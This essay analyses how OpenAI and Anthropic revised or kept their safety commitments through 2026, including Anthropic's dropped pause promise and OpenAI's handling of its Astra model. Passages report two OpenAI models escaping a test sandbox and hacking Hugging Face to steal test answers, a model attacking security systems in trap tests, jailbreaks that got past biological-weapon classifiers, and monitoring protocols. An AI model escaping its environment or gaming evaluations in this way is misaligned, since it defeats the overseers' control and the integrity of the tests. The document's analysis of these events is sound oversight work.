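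But the public, which was supposed to benefit from keeping AGI under the nonprofit's control, took no part in these negotiations. In 2023 Altman had told the US Senate that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". A contract protects a promise well when only one party wants to break it, but not at all when both do. California's agreement with OpenAI has the same weakness, because the state could agree to end it, although an attorney general would have to answer to voters for doing so.

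### Changes before the triggers

OpenAI removed the cap before investors had received anything close to the maximum, and it renegotiated the Microsoft clause without declaring AGI. Both cases fit the prediction that promisers will usually amend a promise early instead of waiting to break it. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI was trying to get out of promises that would soon take effect, because investors' demands and the wish for certainty would explain much of the timing even if AGI were still far off.

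OpenAI's explanations were all about business. It attributed the end of the cap to the number of competing AGI companies. In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft published the same text, saying they wanted to "simplify our partnership" and gain flexibility and certainty. The closest reference to AGI in that text was a remark that the "rapid pace of innovation" required the partnership to keep evolving.

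The Charter clause is the exception, since OpenAI has neither amended it nor explained how it would apply. The company may have left it alone because it still believes in it, or because the clause is so vague that OpenAI loses nothing by keeping it. Investors had a reason to demand an end to the cap, and Microsoft had a reason to demand a better definition of AGI, but nobody stands to lose money from a promise that only OpenAI can declare triggered. Deleting the clause could also start a dispute with California over whether OpenAI was still publishing the Charter it had agreed to publish, and OpenAI has faced no visible penalty for saying nothing about it.

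OpenAI could show which explanation is right by describing how it would carry out the promise. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked it to do this in its first annual report on its mission, and to confirm that it remains committed to the clause. The attorneys general require these reports, and OpenAI had not yet published one when the group made its request.

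## Why did Anthropic drop its commitment to pause?

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic removed the general promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the most demanding thresholds within two years, so the company changed the promise before the trigger occurred, much as OpenAI removed the cap on investors' returns before anyone had reached it. Anthropic explained its decision far more fully than OpenAI did. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea of these policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, led the rewrite. The day it came out, he published a long personal account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), and then argued with critics in the comments.

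### The original promise and its escape clause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it became able to scale up models before it could follow the safety procedures they required. Soon afterwards, Anthropic told the British government that it was adopting the policy unilaterally, and that this commitment was perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

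The escape clause covered only an "extreme emergency", according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. One example was a case where "a clearly bad actor is scaling in so reckless a manner" that a global catastrophe is imminent, and AI would help to stop it. Ordinary competition did not qualify, and Anthropic wrote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

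Version 2, from October 2024, greatly widened the clause. In 2023 it applied only if a rival was on the verge of causing a global catastrophe, but now it was enough for the rival to be dangerously careless and about as advanced as Anthropic. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), notes further conditions: the rival had to pose a serious risk to the world, and Anthropic's own models had to add little to that risk. Anthropic would also have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own systems, and press the US government to act.

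Anthropic did not change its summary of the policy to reflect the escape clause, which was in a footnote. Version 2.0 and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) both describe the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

| Version | Effective date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | Commitment to pause, with an escape clause for an extreme emergency |
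| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Wider escape clause; six months between rounds of tests instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programs; separate thresholds for two levels of AI research ability |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Narrower security standard for ASL-3 |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | No general commitment to pause; new public reports and goals |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI research; explicit freedom to pause |
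| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | More power over outside reviews for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Harder test for whether AI has doubled the pace of AI progress |

### The threshold that Anthropic honoured

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 without having established that its models could help someone make a weapon. According to Karnofsky, it acted because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company looking for an excuse to delay could have waited for that evidence, so acting without it counts in Anthropic's favour.

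ASL-3 has a deployment standard and a security standard. The deployment standard is mainly meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's October 2024 plans had four layers of protection. Anthropic would control who got which kind of access and use classifiers (programs that screen prompts and answers) to block dangerous material immediately. It would also run slower checks for anything the classifiers missed and respond quickly to new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

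The security standard is meant to stop thieves from copying a model's weights. Anthropic planned to require more than one person's approval for access to the weights and to plant fake weights as bait for intruders. It put much of its effort into limiting how fast data could leave its systems, since the weights are large files that take a long time to copy over a slow connection.

On May 14, just before the activation, Anthropic made the security standard easier to meet by excluding all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee secretly working for a foreign government. Anthropic called the change a minor revision. Karnofsky recalls that staff had disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it had to stop even technically sophisticated employees with authorised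 access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it required less, and he thinks Anthropic probably met that lower requirement even without the limits on outgoing data.

The amendment settled that disagreement by adopting the standard Anthropic could meet. That may well have been the sensible reading, but under the stricter one Anthropic would probably have had to delay its models. So even for the threshold it honoured, Anthropic made an amendment shortly before the obligation took effect.

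Karnofsky's best evidence that the policy mattered is the work on jailbreaks. He believes that without something very like the policy, Anthropic's models would not resist jailbreaks as well as they do on the topics that worry the company most. Researchers made classifiers a priority largely because of the policy. Many other teams then had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products, keep them cheap to run, deal with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get partner companies to run the same protections. Most of these people had other priorities, and Karnofsky thinks that without a declared company goal, only some would have helped and the protection would have been weak.

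Karnofsky helped design such policies, and there is no Anthropic without one to compare against. Some other companies later introduced similar classifiers, perhaps following Anthropic's example, though they might have done so anyway. Still, his account is specific about how the policy changed people's work, and he says he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. He is less positive about security, where he worries that the focus on protecting model weights drew attention from duller improvements that would have helped against many kinds of attack.

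Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong and became Karnofsky's most persistent critic, doubted that the jailbreak work had achieved much. He estimated that anyone could get past the protections on a given question with about ten hours of effort, a small part of the work of building a biological weapon. The attack he cited involved a chemical weapon, but Anthropic was applying the protections only to biological ones. One of the people behind that attack replied that they had later beaten the biological filters too, with around 40 hours of work, and that the weakness had since been fixed. The safeguards therefore made misuse harder, but not prohibitively hard.

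### Why the higher levels looked impossible

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had implemented ASL-3 "at reasonable costs" to the company. It did not expect to be able to implement the next levels at reasonable cost.

Karnofsky names two thresholds. A model would reach CBRN-4 if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It would reach AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically accelerate AI development. Anthropic had never spelled out the safeguards for these levels in detail, but people generally understood that it would have to protect its models' weights from state-backed attackers.

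Karnofsky saw no plausible way to put the safeguards in place within two years except by pausing development, "potentially for years", or by prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. If he is right, the safeguards would almost certainly have been missing when the threshold was reached, so the "reasonable probability" of reaching it was roughly the probability of having to stop.

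Anthropic supported its view with a report by RAND, a research institute that has defined five levels of security for model weights. RAND wrote that the highest, SL5, is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. This quotation proves less than it seems to. SL5 is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the world's most capable attackers, but Williams and Freund equate the old ASL-4 security standard with SL4, one level down. RAND's remark doesn't show that SL4 was out of reach, so for that level the argument depends on Karnofsky's judgment. (Critics did not dispute this judgment. Habryka had been telling Anthropic's staff for years that they could not defend against states.)

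The promise also affected how Anthropic assessed its own models. Karnofsky wrote that declaring a model had crossed either line "could be extremely damaging to the company" and do the public little visible good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but outsiders can't easily check this.

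One public episode fits his description. A lower threshold, AI R&D-4, covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to write a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, as a reasonable precaution. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3.0.

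A commenter, aysja, argued that this pressure called for the opposite remedy. If the prospect of a pause tempts a company to understate its risks, the company is bad at governing itself, and removing the commitment to pause leaves it free to release dangerous models. Karnofsky replied that he meant a psychological pressure, like people's reluctance to admit they were wrong, and that it didn't imply a failure of governance. Honest people do feel such pressure, but Anthropic will still lose money whenever it holds a model back for safety, so version 3 can remove only part of the pressure to understate risks.

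### What version 3 removed, kept and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) drops the general promise to pause and the requirement to specify safeguards two levels ahead. It recommends that the whole industry adopt the stronger security that Anthropic had expected to be required to adopt on its own. Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals do.

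The policy now has a table that lists Anthropic's own plans in one column and its recommendations for all developers in another. The two columns differ most in the row on AI that can automate the work of large, top-tier research teams. For such AI, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that using or stealing the model will not make anyone, including teams backed by leading states, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security of about SL4 and controls that even the chief executive could not get around. Anthropic itself promises ambitious research on security, AI analysis of comprehensive records of its own development work, and systematic tests of how its models behave, but it does not guarantee that these measures will be enough.

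Anthropic also added two kinds of public document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets out goals that are "ambitious, yet achievable" but not binding, and Anthropic will grade its own progress toward them. By April 2026 it had reached two of the goals. One was to launch the security research projects, which is easier than making them succeed. Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed goals for the projects.

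Risk Reports, due every three to six months, describe how dangerous Anthropic thinks its models are and why it considers the risk justified. They also cover models that it uses only internally, if those add significant risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) requires both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the report if the company goes ahead largely because rivals are creating similar risks anyway. Outside review is required only if a report covers a model past the research threshold and the public version leaves out important information.

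In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a model past the research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has made that kind of argument. Anthropic will then delay until it matches them.

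Neither situation applies if two companies are nearly level and one of them is careless, which is the case that worries Anthropic most. Williams and Freund describe the new policy as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were lax. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it is clearly ahead.

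Anthropic may still pause voluntarily. In version 3.1, it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases to make its models safer. This describes an intention, and Anthropic could have paused without stating it.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic argues mainly that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one company stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the company that stopped loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

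In 2023 Anthropic hoped that publishing evidence when a model reached an important threshold would convince governments and other companies of the danger and lead them to adopt similar rules. Other companies did write safety frameworks, and several governments began to require them. But the evidence at the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, which makes it hard to show that they are safe but doesn't show that they are dangerous. Experiments in real laboratories take so long that better models are out before the results arrive. Meanwhile, American politics turned toward competitiveness and growth.

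Karnofsky says the rewrite was mainly about fixing design flaws, and that the poor prospects for regulation were already known. His view follows from his three aims for such policies: to make a company work urgently on protections, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. A long voluntary pause was never a core aim for him. He thinks getting responsible companies to slow down alone would be a mistake, and he doesn't believe any leading company would slow down much because of a policy like this.

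If Karnofsky is right about the first aim, a company can drop the threat of a pause and keep most of the benefit. He thinks the old policy worked mostly because everyone at Anthropic knew that the leadership had publicly declared a goal and that missing it would be embarrassing. For example, after Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards, staff would object to proposals to loosen them by pointing out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. He also expects people to work harder toward a goal they can reach than toward one they think is impossible. This is plausible, but he calls it an open question, and the comparison with ASL-3 is imperfect because the people who met that standard worked under a policy that still included the threat of a pause.

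Several people asked Karnofsky why Anthropic didn't pause as a warning to the world. He answered that the evidence is so uncertain that most people would think the company deluded, and that its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also thinks a company in the lead is better placed to propose that everyone slow down than one that has dropped out. He can imagine circumstances in which a unilateral pause would be right and has written about them in a private document, but he doesn't trust himself to define them well enough for a commitment.

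### Was it ever a promise?

Habryka objected that Anthropic had not really committed to pausing "if you can simply change the commitment any time". He compared Anthropic to a website that promises never to share its users' private messages, then changes its privacy policy and shares them all. The users would be annoyed to be told that the old policy had been clear.

Karnofsky answered that "we can revise anytime" was not remotely accurate. He had begun pushing for the change in February 2025, and it took a year of hard work. The policy was therefore somewhat hard to change, partly because so many people treated it as untouchable. But most of the work he describes was internal, and the change did not need the consent of anyone outside the company. Under version 3.1, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the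 Long-Term Benefit Trust. A promise that is slow to change is better than one that can be changed in an afternoon, but outsiders still cannot hold the company to it.

In May 2025, three months after Karnofsky started arguing for a new approach, Anthropic republished its policy as version 2.2 and kept the words "public commitment not to train or deploy." A company can keep its current rules while people inside it argue for new ones, but readers had no way of knowing that a senior adviser on the policy already wanted to abandon its central promise.

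People also disagreed about what Anthropic's employees had told outsiders. Habryka said they had assured him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out, and that he should hold it to its thresholds. His written example is a reply by Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, to someone who had complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic "would actually pause". Hubinger wrote that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the document. According to Mowshowitz, Hubinger also predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force Anthropic to pause, and Habryka set up a prediction market on the question. By April 2026 the market's estimate of that chance was about zero.

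Hubinger defended his answer by saying that he had described what the text said, which was indeed clear, and had not claimed that the text would never change. Habryka thought the word "actually" showed that the critic was asking what Anthropic would do. I think Habryka's reading is right, because someone deciding whether to trust a company cares about what it will do, and Hubinger gave no hint that Anthropic might rewrite the conditions first.

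Karnofsky conceded part of the complaint, writing that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". He also accepted that there was probably some truth in claims that people had made career decisions because of the promise, but he had seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom. It is fair to ask for such examples, though private conversations rarely leave records. Habryka did not direct the complaint at Karnofsky himself, and thought Karnofsky had been consistent for years.

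Most of the critics did not want Anthropic to keep the promise. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to drop it, but he also thought the company was wrong to have published it and was accountable for breaking it. Mowshowitz preferred an open change to a silent breach later, and concluded that the company's remaining commitments were only statements of intent. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the company had misjudged how politics would develop and that the new commitments still had "some heft" because they let outsiders verify more.

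### GovAI's mixed verdict

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive as they studied it. They thought dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A company that breaks a promise to pause attracts scrutiny and perhaps regulation, probably much more than one that publishes a report admitting high risk and then releases the model. They also worried that other companies would weaken their own promises without adding new reports. But they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so they did not think the public had lost much.

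They saw three choices for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small. They preferred the third choice, which was to drop the promise, explain why, and offer something else.

Anthropic could also have promised a pause with a fixed maximum length, such as three months, which would have been a real sacrifice but still let it compete. Williams and Freund suggest smaller additions, including minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals and a board vote before the release of very capable models. Karnofsky's general answer to such proposals is that companies should make only commitments they are confident will turn out to be good. This is a sound reason to avoid a promise that could halt the company for years, but a weak reason to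 avoid promising a board vote.

Williams and Freund's other main complaint was that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to leave out of its reports. Karnofsky had already addressed this complaint, arguing that outside review is new and risky. He said an unreasonable reviewer could damage Anthropic by citing confidential information that the company cannot discuss in public, and that it is hard to find qualified reviewers without ties to its staff. He hoped to begin regular reviews soon, before the policy required them. Version 3.2 of the policy partly addressed the complaint by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request a review and approve the reviewer.

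### Insincerity, learning or bad design?

Anthropic may have made the promise in 2023 to gain goodwill, expecting to drop it once keeping it would hurt the company. It may have been sincere and changed its mind as it learned more. Or it may have sincerely made a promise that no company in its position was likely to keep.

The ASL-3 episode is weak evidence about whether Anthropic was sincere or opportunistic. Anthropic kept the promise when the burden of doing so was moderate and withdrew it when that burden threatened to become enormous, and either kind of company could have done that.

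Some evidence suggests that the promise was insincere. Employees used it to answer critics, and Anthropic did not correct the impression they gave. Karnofsky writes that when he first promoted these policies, he already thought it "robustly unachievable" to protect model weights from states if powerful AI came very soon, and that he expected to "figure something out" if that happened. He did not work at Anthropic then, but Amodei did, and he told Patel in 2023 that a government determined to steal the weights would succeed.

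Anthropic had never fully defined the ASL-4 and ASL-5 safeguards, so it could have written definitions that were easy to meet and kept saying it would pause if it failed to meet them. It considered this and decided that it would undermine the spirit of the policy. A company that cared only about appearances would probably have done so to avoid a week of headlines about abandoned safety promises.

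Anthropic learned that tests give ambiguous results, which is a good reason to replace fixed lists of safeguards with reports that weigh the evidence. It is a weaker reason to drop the pause because, as aysja pointed out, a company that can't tell how dangerous its models are has more reason for caution than one that can. The difficulty of the security wasn't new information either, since Anthropic had written in 2023 that ASL-4 security would probably take years of planning.

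I think the best explanation is that the commitment was badly designed. Anthropic promised to pause indefinitely if it lacked safeguards that it had not defined and did not know how to build, and it made almost no allowance for competitors. When the threshold came close, even employees who cared a great deal about safety had reasons to change the text. But the flaw was visible from the start, and Anthropic left it in place for more than two years while benefiting from the goodwill the promise earned. The company deserves some blame for that, even if nobody set out to deceive.

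Internal records could settle more of this. Notes from 2023 might show what Anthropic's leaders expected to do if they reached ASL-4 without the required security. Its accounts might show whether it ever prepared financially for a pause, as it had committed to do. Mowshowitz has said he will publicly admit he was wrong about Anthropic if it pauses for an extended period at serious cost to itself. Its delays to training later in 2026 count as such a pause to the extent that they were long and expensive.

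Karnofsky's account suggests another test. If the threat of a pause made Anthropic reluctant to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, it should now do so more readily. The first signs are mixed. In version 3.1, one way to reach the research threshold was for AI to double the pace of progress Anthropic would otherwise have expected. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also requires progress to be twice as fast as in the fastest extended period Anthropic had seen without significant help from AI, and further acceleration must now seem likely rather than just possible. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid a false alarm caused by a poor forecast, but the change makes the threshold harder to reach. Crossing it still brings obligations, including an outside review if Anthropic withholds important information and a delay if it is clearly in the lead.

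## What did OpenAI do when a model reached its highest risk threshold?

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before it had to decide whether to keep it. OpenAI left a similar promise in place. In August 2026, its own tests suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the highest risk level for hacking. OpenAI told the public, delayed the model and held back some training, but it continued part of the work on Astra and released the model four weeks later.

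### What OpenAI had promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the version in force at the time, covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. For each, OpenAI set a High threshold, at which a model makes an existing danger much worse, and a Critical threshold, at which it could create a new kind of danger. The framework addresses harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

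A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, with no human helping it, it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity for "many" well-protected systems that matter in the real world. It also reaches the threshold if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, and a hardened system has strong protections.

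If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". But OpenAI has not defined the Critical standard. An appendix gives several pages of examples of refusals, monitoring and security measures, all for the High level.

The word "specified" makes this promise much weaker than it first appears. Anthropic's old pause would have lasted until Anthropic could follow the safety procedures a model required, but OpenAI's duty to halt, read literally, ends once OpenAI has written its requirements down. A company could do that in a day, so keeping the promise might take little more than writing a document.

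A separate rule in the framework closes part of this gap. Once a model is Critical, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, even if it never plans to release the model. But OpenAI decides what is sufficient. Its leaders appoint the members of the advisory group that assesses the safeguards, and can make decisions without the group. The board's safety committee can overrule the leaders. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the website AI Lab Watch, called the 2025 version clearly better than the one before, but said it "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance.

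OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level. Almost sixteen months later it had not done so, and the standard was still blank. OpenAI had a good reason for leaving it blank at first, as Anthropic did with ASL-4, because nobody yet knew what to specify. But the delay meant that OpenAI had to decide how strict its standard should be while a valuable new model was on hold.

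In the 2023 version, OpenAI planned to rerun its capability tests on a model with safeguards in place to check whether the model was still Critical. In 2025, it called this approach "flawed". Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had also said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk. Under the 2025 rules, it can release a High or even a Critical model if it judges the safeguards sufficient.

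### The disputes of February and July

The first public argument about whether OpenAI was following the 2025 framework concerned the High threshold. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, became the first to reach it for cybersecurity. The framework's precautions for such a model include safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) when the company uses it internally on a large scale. Safety experts accused OpenAI of skipping these safeguards. OpenAI replied that it needed them only when a model combined High hacking ability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work alone for extended periods (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*). It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy.

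The framework's text gives each side some support. Its list of precautions contains no such condition, and the words OpenAI relied on, "in conjunction with", come from the adjacent description of the risk. Elsewhere, however, the framework gives long-range autonomy as the reason to require a report on misalignment safeguards for a High model, which fits OpenAI's reading. But OpenAI had classed long-range autonomy as a subject for research and had not promised to test for it before each release. It could therefore avoid the obligation by finding that a model lacked long-range autonomy, even though it had no settled way to measure it.

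In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the test. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI had rated Sol as High for hacking that same month in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model's launch.

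Several outside experts told Nolan that the models seemed to have passed the Critical threshold. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, said it looked "awfully like" the criteria had been met. Tyler Johnson, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, reached the same conclusion from "a plain reading". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI did not answer the question and said it would publish a technical report after finishing a review.

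One incident could hardly satisfy the part of the definition about zero-day exploits, which calls for exploits of every severity in many systems. Johnson himself pointed out that this part might require something more serious, such as control of a computer's kernel, the most privileged part of its operating system. The incident fits the part about novel attacks better, because the models planned and carried out an attack on another company with nobody directing them. But outsiders didn't know how well protected the targets were. They also didn't know what OpenAI had asked the models to do, so they couldn't check whether the models had started from only a general goal.

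OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. That may help to explain the incident, but it doesn't affect whether the model reached the threshold, because OpenAI's framework measures what a model can do when it refuses almost nothing.

In August, OpenAI repeated that it rated Sol High, not Critical, and gave no separate rating for the unreleased model. Later tests offer some support for the rating of Sol, which was much worse at hacking than Astra. Still, OpenAI had more to lose from a Critical rating in July than a month later, because Sol was already on sale.

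### From the first warning to release

On August 6, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking abilities. Astra had played no part in the July break-ins. The next day, OpenAI announced its conclusion and stricter security for work on the model. It would isolate test environments, restrict the model's access to networks and tools, and better protect its weights. It paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet these requirements and began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

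A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Axios thought OpenAI might be the first leading AI company to commit to slowing down one of its own models because of the model's hacking abilities.

OpenAI gave a fuller account on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this form of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI was also moving work on Astra into more secure environments, starting with safety research, and many tasks had not yet resumed.

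On August 28, OpenAI restarted the large run. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it formally designated Astra as Critical, its first model to get that rating, and announced that the safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI launched the model on September 3. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT users would follow within days. OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers.

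OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two long tests that provide the best evidence for the rating. Experts gave Astra a goal, some source code and ordinary research tools, then supervised it without offering ideas. In 29 hours it found previously unknown flaws in a widely used web browser and built a working attack from them. That copy of the browser lacked some protections, so the experts asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. In the other test, Astra took no more than 12 hours to get from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system.

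Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is weaker evidence because the test is built from known flaws, and OpenAI acknowledged that the model might have learned about some of them in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that.

### What stopped, and for how long

OpenAI's announcements describe at least five different pauses, some of which began before it had reached any conclusion about Astra.

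| Work that stopped | What prompted the pause | What continued | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running advanced models on research computers where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | The July incident | A limited, more secure way of running code, which OpenAI restored "fairly quickly" | Different for each type of work |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, including some training of Astra | Mainly the July incident | Other research and work on products | Two weeks |
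| Work on Astra that fell short of the new security requirements | The Critical threshold | Astra training and tests that met the requirements | From August 7, with many tasks still on hold on August 18 |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run, for a future version of Astra | Both, by OpenAI's August account | Smaller training runs and tests | Until August 28, from a date OpenAI did not give |
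| Some smaller experimental runs | OpenAI did not specify | The large run, after August 28 | Still on hold on September 1 |

The two-week pause got the most attention. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that it was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development because of safety concerns. But outsiders can learn little about the framework from it. OpenAI had disclosed the incident by July 25, so if the pause began then, it was over or nearly over when OpenAI announced its conclusion about Astra. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In September, however, it wrote that it had paused for two weeks after the incident to strengthen its training systems. The pause on non-compliant Astra work is the only one that OpenAI clearly tied to the threshold alone.

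OpenAI wrote that the changes had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figures. Experts had told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the break-ins probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is less than 0.01% of OpenAI's $250 billion order from Microsoft.

The monitoring is a continuing expense, which OpenAI estimated at about 20% of the computing used for the inference being monitored (inference means running a model, as opposed to updating it). If OpenAI spent $100 million on running models in monitored training and tests, monitoring would cost roughly another $20 million. The total cost of training would rise by less than 20%, because the estimate leaves out the computing that updates the model. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI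 aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting something suspicious. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the work.

The delay to Astra may have been the largest loss, but it is also the hardest to measure. Four weeks passed between the warning and the release, but OpenAI had not announced a release date beforehand, so it may have lost anywhere from a few days of sales to the full four weeks.

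### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

OpenAI's conduct on August 7 is the best evidence that the promise worked. The company had only preliminary results and strong commercial reasons to keep testing quietly, but it announced the problem within a day, while many of its safeguards were not ready. This is better evidence than Anthropic's activation of ASL-3, which did not require a pause. OpenAI also disclosed more than it had to, since its framework promised published test results only for major releases and Astra was still in development.

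The formal designation on September 1 delayed nothing, because OpenAI announced at the same time that Astra was safe to release. But OpenAI could have used the threshold's vague wording to avoid the designation. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that it solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. However, Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's own long tests covered one browser and one operating system, so it could have argued that two systems are not "many".

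OpenAI had another reason to be frank, though, because calling a model dangerously capable also advertises its capability. When OpenAI launched the model two days later, it said "Welcome to the AGI era".

The first argument against OpenAI is that it never fully halted the development of Astra. On August 7 it paused only the work that did not meet its new requirements, and wrote that it was taking these steps so that further development could happen "safely and securely". Some training continued, and OpenAI restarted the large run for a more advanced version of the model without waiting for the formal designation.

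In its defense, OpenAI could argue that it had "specified" its new security requirements on August 7, so the duty to halt ended almost as soon as it arose. That would fit the text, but OpenAI never identified those requirements as the missing Critical standard, and on August 18 it said it had defined them over the previous weeks and had only "started implementing" them. OpenAI could also argue that the duty did not begin until September 1, when it formally rated Astra as Critical. But then a company could postpone a halt by taking longer over its tests. This argument is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's practice of treating a model as past a threshold when it can't rule that out.

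OpenAI's actions fit the framework's other rule much better. That rule, which requires sufficient safeguards during development, allows work that is secure enough to continue and requires the rest to stop, which is roughly what happened. So OpenAI can reasonably claim to have followed the framework, but only if the sentence about halting requires much less than most readers would have thought. Nolan, for example, described that sentence as a pledge to pause development until OpenAI had worked out better ways of controlling its models.

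It is harder to judge whether the safeguards were sufficient, because OpenAI's leaders based that decision on an internal report and published only a summary. Some of the published results are encouraging. OpenAI set traps in which models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Four private companies looked for serious ways around Astra's protections and found none that met OpenAI's criteria.

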